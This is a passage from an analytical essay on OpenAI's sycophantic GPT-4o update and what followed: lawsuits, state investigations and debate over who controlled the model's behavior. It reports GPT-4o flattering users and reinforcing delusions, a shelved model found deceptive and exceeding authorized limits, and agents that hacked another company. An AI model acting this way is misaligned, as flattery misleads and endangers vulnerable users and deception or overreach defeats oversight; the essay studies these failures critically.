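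If hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every day, as the Times reports, a 5 percent increase would add at least 10 million. New sign-ups, faster answers or better image tools could have raised the number without a more flattering model. But Turley announced the goal together with a complaint about how the safer model came across, so staff could reasonably have concluded that a warmer manner would help. Neither newspaper reports whether OpenAI reached the target.

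The 5 percent growth target also did not break any commitment OpenAI had published. In August, the company had rejected time spent as a measure of success but said it still tracked whether people came back daily. Its "red-line principles" of 27 October forbade manipulation, but a manager could pursue the target without believing it involved any.

The safety staff also had some successes that month. OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or unusual attachment. Altman took the progress as a reason to loosen restrictions. In mid-October he wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica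 might affect users' well-being, but Altman had announced the plan before the council considered that question.

His confidence is hard to assess. Altman had earlier described the people at risk as a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states, but mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the danger. They cited studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That range can't be compared directly with the 0.07 percent of users in whom OpenAI saw possible psychosis or mania, because many people who are prone to delusions never develop one, and those who do may not reveal it to ChatGPT. Altman was more cautious later in October, when he said at a public question-and-answer session that he didn't expect this to be the last such challenge with a model.

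### The December memo on user signals

Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November 2025, and Altman responded with a "code red" memo to staff. He wanted the company to pause side projects, such as its video generator Sora, for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, his first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", which he said should achieve results such as the top position on LM Arena. That was an odd target for a company trying to avoid flattery, because the site's voters had often preferred validation on moral and personal matters. Altman also wanted more personalization, in which ChatGPT uses remembered facts and past conversations to adapt to each person.

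Of the later decisions, this one is the most similar to April's. Altman was asking for more of a kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and this time OpenAI knew the danger. The Journal reports that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. The article does not report what the safety staff thought of the memo, although some employees had previously warned about overusing such signals.

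OpenAI replied that balancing user feedback with other checks lets it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable", and that it had limited the influence of feedback in training. Such measures are a sensible kind of remedy, but OpenAI did not disclose the limit or how it chose it, so outsiders cannot tell how much room Altman's request left.

Executives released GPT-5.2 the following week, overruling some employees who had asked for more time to improve it. Schechner and colleagues do not say that those employees were worried about safety or flattery. The model must have been nearly finished when Altman sent the memo, so its good results in an outside safety study are weak evidence of the memo's effects. The later model GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test. Transluce found it less likely to encourage delusions and unhealthy dependence, which suggests that greater use of user signals,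 if it happened, did not bring back the worst behavior.

### GPT-4o's retirement

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Three months earlier, Altman had promised that paying adults would keep access to the model, at least for the time being. He also called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was causing some of them harm they did not want.

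OpenAI's public explanation was that few people still used GPT-4o. In internal meetings, officials said the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. Mint attributes this to people briefed on the decision but does not name the officials. If this account is right, concern about harm outweighed the wishes of the model's most devoted users.

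Those users protested, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded Altman's retirement instead of GPT-4o's. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt the previous April and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. His account shows why the company could not treat every attachment to GPT-4o as harmful, though neither his account nor a single lawsuit can show how the model affected people on average.

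OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, takes this to mean about 100,000 people, while Mint says it could be hundreds of thousands. The share was bound to be small, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose the model.

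The small audience also made this decision easier than the one in August. OpenAI risked losing some loyal subscribers, but not disappointing the hundreds of millions of people who used the default. Altman had said in August that the company would watch usage to decide when to retire GPT-4o. Even when OpenAI acted against its users' wishes, it publicly justified the decision with a measure of their behavior.

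OpenAI also tried to keep what people had liked about GPT-4o. When developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it considered complaints that GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth were missing. Users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this approach some support, if OpenAI can train for warmth without also training for agreement.

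### The May 2025 promises against the record

By October 2026, OpenAI had kept several of the promises it made after the rollback. The table covers the promises for which there is some later evidence, and uses the tests proposed earlier for whether they were kept.

| Promise | Later record | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the model away from sycophancy | OpenAI trained GPT-5 against flattery, and it scored much better than GPT-4o | Largely kept, though without a comparison with HH |
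| Let users choose among personalities | ChatGPT offers several styles, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm | Kept |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | OpenAI has published scores since August 2025, but no score that would stop a launch | Partly kept |
| Make personal advice a larger part of safety work | OpenAI tests answers to people in distress and for emotional reliance | Partly kept; long conversations are still difficult |
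| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has named no long-term measure; the October 2025 target counted daily users | No public evidence |
| Give testers' judgment more weight | No known case in which testers' doubts about flattery changed a release | No public evidence |
| Block launches over behavior even when A/B tests look good | OpenAI has shelved a model, but for other faults | Not shown for flattery |

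The shelved model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after internal safety tests found deception and a failure to stay within the model's authorized limits. OpenAI had strong reasons to take such findings seriously because its agents had broken into another company's systems earlier that summer.

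This is good evidence that bad behavior can now stop a release at OpenAI, but weak evidence that flattery would. An agent that goes beyond its instructions can cause damage that its user and the press will notice at once, whereas a user who receives undeserved praise may click thumbs-up. The hard case is a model that does well in its A/B test because it flatters people, and no report on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI had to give up such a result.

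### The private lawsuits

Families and former users began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, filed a wrongful-death suit. By early 2026, California had enough similar cases for a judge to group them. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" and includes the suit by Allan Brooks, the Canadian who spent three weeks believing he had discovered a dangerous form of mathematics.

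Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but it doesn't establish that any of the claims are true. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, the suits arise from GPT-4o and the court found common questions of law and fact.

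Reports differ on the number of cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and Mint both count 13. Not all of the cases concern deaths, although MLex's headline suggests they do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' request, filed in November 2025, when there were eight cases, five of them for wrongful death. In four of those five, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and use the alleged violation to support a negligence claim.

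National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, while a claim over a service usually requires proof of carelessness. The court had not settled such preliminary questions by late May 2026.

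HH could have caused hardly any of the best-known harm, because it was in general use for only a few days in late April 2025. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before its release. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI restored the March version, GG. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI gave HH to a small group before its release, and the model could have strengthened a delusion that continued under GG. But the reports on these cases attribute the harm to GPT-4o in general and do not single out HH.

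HH could still matter in court as evidence of what OpenAI knew. Negligence depends partly on whether a company should have foreseen a danger. By 2 May 2025, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that HH's behavior raised safety concerns about mental health. Soelberg's relatives and Brooks can argue that the company had been warned before the worst events in their cases. Raine's parents can't make that argument and would need earlier evidence, such as the strange emails that reached Altman in March.

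The number of reported cases can also be misleading. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, so it would appear in most cases from that period even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors. To show that it was worse, someone would have to compare the number of cases per user for each model.

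In a related case, Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court, while his mother's estate sued separately in state court. OpenAI argued that the two suits were improper duplicates. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument and let the federal case continue because the suits raise different questions about how GPT-4o allegedly caused each death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether the model had caused either death.

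New cases keep arriving. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Florida's lawsuit and the subpoena

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Altman of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). It wants up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law, plus damages and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

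Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed" toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), which describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. OpenAI was writing about the April 2025 update and attributed the problem to a mistake in how it used feedback. The admission therefore shows that HH was flattering, but not that OpenAI wanted it to be or that every version of GPT-4o was equally bad.

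The complaint has better evidence about later versions. It cites Steven Adler's analysis of Brooks's chat logs, in which ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of exchanges and flattered him in 91 percent. Those rates are very high for a conversation after the rollback, though it was a single extreme case. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is less informative, since "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

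Florida's most specific claim about a rushed launch concerns an earlier release. The state alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could introduce GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* dates the launch to May 2024. If proven, the claim would show how OpenAI handled an earlier conflict over safety, but not who approved HH.

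An investigation by other states may come closer to answering that question. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. Méndez and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, report that the subpoena seeks documents on user engagement and retention, among many other subjects. The Wall Street Journal's list, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, also includes "model sycophancy". OpenAI confirmed that it had received the subpoena and said it would engage constructively with the states, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

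The size of the coalition is uncertain. Lyn (2026) puts it at 42 in the title of *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* and credits the Journal, but neither Reuters nor the Journal passage that Goddard quotes gives a figure. Lyn also says that 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI and its competitors, so the number taking part in the investigation may differ from the number who signed the letter.

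A subpoena is a demand for documents and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. This one covers both retention and sycophancy, the two sides of the April decision. The retention documents could show how much better HH did than GG in the A/B test, and the sycophancy documents could include the Model Behavior team's Slack channel. Investigators usually keep such material confidential unless they file a case or reach a settlement. No unsealed document or court ruling on the decision to launch HH appears to have been published by mid-October 2026.

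### Eight more state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced delusions and encouraged dangerous behavior, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a republished Reuters story.

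Arizona's version is the most relevant to the April update. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI built in "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". This resembles OpenAI's own account of a weakened primary reward signal. But Mayes says the company was trying to maximize compulsive use among minors, while OpenAI says it made a training mistake and failed to notice it. Flattering answers alone can't prove Mayes's claim, so Arizona would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

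The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, under which they must show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. This could make the company's written policies more binding than they were inside OpenAI in April 2025. If a company publicly says that its chatbot should not flatter people and then sells one that does, a state can argue that the company misled customers. OpenAI could answer that the Model Spec openly describes a target its models do not yet fully meet.

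Besides flattery, the suits cover violence, medical advice, children's data and AI agents that hacked other companies. Arkansas wants to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. A court could therefore rule against OpenAI on several of these claims without deciding whether it had put user approval ahead of its behavior policy.

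OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "no system is perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that new safeguards do not prove the chatbot is now safe enough. No court has yet found any of their allegations to be true, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

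## Who decided what the model was like

People can decide what a chatbot is like without approving anything. Investigators may eventually find the message in which somebody at OpenAI approved HH, but it would only settle who had the authority to launch it. Similarly, at a newspaper, readers' clicks influence which stories run, an editor approves the next day's front page, and the owner may have decided years ago that clicks matter more than the editor's taste.

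For HH, "Who decided?" can mean who could approve or stop the release, whose actions made the model flatter people, or who set the rule for cases where users and testers disagreed about the model.

### Authority to launch

No published source names the person or group that approved HH. Nick Turley oversaw the update, so product leaders very probably had a say. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) claims that OpenAI's safety team "was overruled by a 30-year-old marketeer" with final decision-making power. The New York Times gives Turley's age as 30 but doesn't support the rest of the claim. Its article identifies the objectors as the Model Behavior team and doesn't say who overruled them.

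As chief executive, Sam Altman could presumably have stopped the launch. He had settled at least one earlier argument over a launch himself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he recalled that most of his colleagues had doubted the first version of ChatGPT would be any good, and that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". But HH was supposed to be a subtle update, so he may have left that decision to others. His cheerful post on 25 April shows that he knew about the release, but not whether he knew about the testers' doubts.

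The Model Behavior team could object to the update but apparently could not stop the launch. Outside critics had more effect, although they had no formal power. By the Sunday after the release, complaints from OpenAI's "most vocal users," as Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them, had helped outweigh the favorable averages from the A/B test. Testers had already said that something felt wrong, but the critics identified the fault and posted screenshots publicly.

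### Influence on the model's behavior

Users influenced the model without deciding much about how it behaved. Someone who clicked thumbs-up on praise for a wedding toast may have unintentionally contributed to ChatGPT praising a stranger's decision to stop taking medication, because OpenAI combined that click with many others and trained the model on the result.

The engineers who weighted the reward signals had more direct influence. When the signals conflicted, the weights determined whether the candid or the flattering answer scored higher, without anyone looking at the individual case. By choosing the weights, the engineers had already answered a version of the question that managers later faced when they decided whether to launch.

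The Model Behavior team had shaped ChatGPT more than its defeat over HH suggests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it had helped turn the chatbot over the years from a "prudent robot" into a "warm, empathetic friend". Its members objected to HH's gushing, but they were hardly opposed to a friendly chatbot.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's written behavior policy, is harder to attribute to particular people. OpenAI said in March 2026 that anyone at the company could comment on the Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people had contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approved the final updates. If it worked this way a year earlier, much of the company backed the rule against sycophancy. But the rule could affect HH only through training and testing, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

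### The rule for conflicting evidence

OpenAI had published no rule for what to do when A/B test results conflicted with its expert testers' judgment. It probably had no firm internal rule either, since it wrote in its 2 May postmortem, "We then had a decision to make". If so, whoever made that decision also set the rule, at least for this case.

Product leaders had made the release of a popular version more likely by turning return rate into an important measure. In March 2025, a Stratechery interviewer asked Altman whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be more valuable in five years, and he chose the site. He was talking about business strategy, and nothing shows that the remark affected HH. But employees who shared his view would have found it hard to argue that a popular version should wait.

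The Model Spec gave managers no guidance in April 2025 either, though OpenAI said in its March 2026 post that the Spec should help people "make consistent product decisions".

### The launch as a value decision

Some critics see the launch as more than a technical mistake. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. An essay on jasmi.news calls sycophancy an alignment problem "but not at the model level", because OpenAI could make GPT-4o less sycophantic and eventually did. The essay attributes the problem to the company's competing goals, such as raising its valuation and building something people will pay for.

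The argument that the launch was a choice between values has four premises:

1. OpenAI's written policy rejected flattery.
2. The user metrics favored a version that flattered.
3. Managers could have withheld that version, and they released it.
4. Managers who release a version that meets one standard and fails another are ranking the standard it meets above the one it fails.

It follows that the managers in effect ranked measured approval above written policy.

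The first three premises are hard to dispute. Fortune pointed out the conflict with the Model Spec while paying users were still waiting for the rollback. OpenAI confirmed that users in the A/B test had liked the new version and described withholding the update as a real option. The second premise holds even if users liked HH for another reason, such as better code, because the version they preferred still flattered them.

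The fourth premise is false as it stands. A restaurant that serves bad oysters has not put profits above its customers' health if nobody in the kitchen knew the oysters were bad. So the argument depends on what the managers knew, or could easily have found out.

### The defense that it was an error

Nathan Lambert is the best-known defender of the view that OpenAI simply made an error in training and evaluation. Willison (2025) called the incident "an AI personality bug", and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reported no sign of intent in the old system prompt. If they are right, the managers thought they were releasing a better assistant and never saw a choice between user approval and behavior policy.

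The launch alone doesn't refute this defense. A manager who cares a great deal about flattery might still release a version that seems unlikely to flatter users, so an outsider can't tell from the launch whether the manager thought flattery was unlikely or expected it and didn't much mind.

The best reply is that OpenAI has not reported any attempt to find out, before the launch, why the testers were uneasy. The managers knew about the unease, and the testers' job included judging whether a model fitted the Spec. People who are uncertain about a possible harm but care a lot about it will usually accept some inconvenience to find out whether it is real, and a week's delay would have been a small one. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the testers' unease to Chesterton's fence, G. K. Chesterton's example of a fence that nobody should remove before learning why it is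 there.

Sycophancy was also an obvious thing to check when OpenAI's testers disliked a new version's tone. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, according to the Times. When HH came out, the blogger Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for flattery "for months now". (A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users for a company's benefit.) He had already advised people to tell the chatbot that someone else had written their work, so that it would praise the work less.

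The claim that the sycophancy was a mistake holds up against the charge that OpenAI wanted a flattering model. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quotes Mowshowitz as saying the company was "optimizing for engagement", which comes close to that charge. Lambert points out that OpenAI's costs also rise when people spend more time in ChatGPT, though he adds that the company must protect its huge user base, its biggest advantage.

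But the defense does not excuse how the managers handled the disagreement. They gave measured user approval more weight than the judgment of people who knew the policy well, and they did not wait to learn what was bothering those people. This put approval ahead of policy, whether or not anyone meant it to. The defense is weaker still if the team had named the fault before the launch, as employees who described a Slack channel about sycophancy say it had.

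### The defense that users should get what they like

Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said the persona she talked to on GPT-4o had made her feel understood and more confident. She called the experience "so healing on so many levels", according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, To Vima's reprint of the Wall Street Journal's February 2026 report. Brandon Estrella, who credits the model with talking him out of suicide, called getting rid of it "evil". When adults say a model helps them, OpenAI's staff seem poorly placed to tell them they are mistaken.

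In 2020, some OpenAI employees worried about people who had become attached to the companion app Replika, while others replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Shields (2025), in *What ChatGPT's tone reveals about our cultural values*, argues that calling a chatbot "too nice" is a value judgment. She connects that judgment to a habit in health care of treating emotional nuance as inefficient.

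Shields is right that a chatbot's manner has no neutral setting. This supports the argument she might seem to be resisting, because it means that releasing HH was a value judgment, just as withholding it for being too flattering would have been.

The written policy already let people have encouragement if they asked for it, which weakens the charge of paternalism. HH gave encouragement to everybody, including people who wanted an honest opinion and couldn't easily tell they weren't getting one. Praise gives a novelist what she wants if she asked to be cheered on, but not if she asked whether chapter three works. OpenAI later explained that rules at this level of the Spec "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and should give way only to explicit instructions.

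What people like in the moment can also work against what they want for themselves. Thrive Global's *The High Cost of AI Flattery* quotes Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that unquestioning validation attracts people "even as that validation risks eroding their judgment".

Joe Edelman has worked on a broader version of this problem for years. He coined "time well spent" as a standard for judging online services and now belongs to the Meaning Alignment Institute, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. On the show, he discussed full-stack alignment, the idea that institutions as well as AI systems need to serve what people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) illustrates the problem with a user who wants meaningful connection. A recommender system measures that wish as engagement, the company measures it as daily active users, and the market measures it as quarterly revenue.

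On this view, a company that follows its metrics may not be respecting its users' preferences, because it never learned what they were. A lonely man may want more friends, but OpenAI's dashboard records only that he came back to ChatGPT. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would preserve more of what people care about as information passes from users to companies and markets. But somebody has to interpret what people care about, and a company that claims to know what its users value could end up more paternalistic than one that counts their clicks.

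The objection is partly right. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its remaining users in ChatGPT were choosing it from a menu, and many of them knew its manner well. OpenAI (2026) also said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" elsewhere. These people have a real claim to be consulted before the company removes something they rely on. But Munmun De Choudhury, a member of OpenAI's well-being council, gave the reason for caution when she said that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it". None of this justifies giving HH to everyone by default.

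### Returning users and a quick reversal

OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. By giving this reason, OpenAI accepts that it gave weight to the return rate. The reason could justify how the company ranked its evidence, but it can't show that the company did no ranking.

As a justification, the return rate accounts for some kinds of benefit and harm better than others, because it counts people and ignores how much each of them gains or loses. Mowshowitz similarly expects A/B tests and thumbs data to go wrong wherever "the median and mean outcomes are optimized at very different points". If flattery pleases most users slightly and harms a few badly, the median user gains even when users as a group lose. The return rate need not fall at all if those few keep coming back. OpenAI can reasonably use it to learn whether ChatGPT is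 useful to most people, but not to rule out severe harm to a few.

The remaining objection is that OpenAI fixed the fault within days, which does count in the company's favor. If managers had wanted a chatbot with HH's manner, they would probably have defended it for longer or only toned it down. But the breach of policy became obvious at the same time as the public anger, so we can't tell from the withdrawal which of them led OpenAI to act. A better test would be a version that broke the rule but drew few complaints. GG, the version OpenAI went back to, comes close, because it still flattered users and the company kept it for its other strengths.

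A quick correction also doesn't change what the managers knew when they launched HH, and news of it may not have reached everyone affected. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that the answers they received could have fueled their anger or encouraged impulsive actions. The company explained the fault on its website, but someone who had quit a job that weekend on ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read the explanation.

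### Who would be in charge under each remedy

OpenAI and its critics have suggested several ways to prevent another HH, and each would give the final say to somebody different.

| Remedy | Who would be in charge | Likely effect on HH |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for behavior staff | The expert testers | A delay, if they had felt strongly enough to use it |
| Launch-blocking tests | Whoever writes the tests and sets the passing score | No launch, if a test had covered praise for bad plans |
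| Long-term satisfaction measures | Users, some months later | None before the launch |
| User-chosen personalities | Each user | Little, because HH was the default |
| Public input on the Model Spec | OpenAI, with advice from the public | Little, because the Spec already rejected flattery |
| Outside audit | An auditor, or a regulator who can act on the findings | A named approver, and perhaps a more careful decision |

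The main weakness of a veto is that it would let a few people impose their taste on hundreds of millions, since the Model Behavior team had only roughly 14 researchers in September 2025. Colleagues who work on the same chatbot every day may also get used to its faults. Nobody has reported that the team objected to GG, for example. Letting managers try to persuade the testers, as Mowshowitz suggests, would at least make both sides explain their reasoning.

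The advantage of launch-blocking tests is that a company can set the passing score before anyone knows which popular model will fail. But the tests detect only the faults that somebody thought of, so Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to test everything in the Spec and also hold a "massive brainstorm session" about what else might go wrong. A company could also lower a passing score under pressure, so it matters who is allowed to change it.

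Long-term satisfaction is slow to measure. OpenAI released a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks on average. If the company had waited three months to learn how satisfied people were with a version, it would usually have replaced that version before the results came in. The results could still have improved the training of later models.

Letting users choose a personality would suit someone like Lampret, who knows what she wants from a chatbot. But people who badly need to hear an objection can choose the setting least likely to give them one. Many others will never open the menu, so OpenAI, which says that "the defaults of a model are powerful", would still decide most of what they get.

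Georgetown Law (2025) published a list of possible interventions that November, including several that an outside auditor could check. Companies would make particular executives responsible for sycophancy, publish their approval process and record who authorized each release. They would also separate safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue. Under such a system, the public would know who had approved HH.

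However, an audit's usefulness depends on the standard it applies. In April 2025, an auditor could have reported that HH did not follow the Model Spec. But OpenAI had said publicly that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and it had published no rule against launching a version that its testers disliked. The auditor might have had to conclude that the managers had broken no procedure.

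### Asking the public

OpenAI had begun to consult the public before it released the April GPT-4o update. In its February 2025 post about the Model Spec, it mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and the rules it proposed for them. After the rollback, it promised to look for more "democratic feedback", and in August it published the results of a survey about how its models should behave.

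OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins from the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. The process had four steps:

1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.
2. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers according to the Spec.
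3. Where the two rankings differed, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the Spec.
4. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranker on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than people's support for the Spec. OpenAI singled out honesty, fairness and objectivity as areas of high agreement but didn't mention the rule against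 sycophancy.

For studying flattery, the method has one clear advantage over thumbs data because OpenAI wrote or selected the prompts in advance, so participants had no personal stake in being told they were right. They also gave reasons, which a click does not include. A researcher who read those reasons could infer that people would want a model to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The fully automated method missed this, but only it could handle far more participants.

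The main weakness is that the public only advises OpenAI, which makes the final decisions. The company chose the prompts and was less willing to change rules that had higher authority in the Spec. It didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI itself raises concerns about legitimacy, mainly because people may find the automated steps hard to follow. It had some reason to make the final decisions itself, because participants judged each answer in isolation and might, for instance, have approved of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

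Making this process much more democratic would probably not have stopped HH, because the participants helped revise the Spec, and the Spec already told the model not to flatter people. OpenAI could instead describe to the public a chatbot that most users prefer but its own testers distrust, and ask how long the company should wait before releasing it and who should have the final say.
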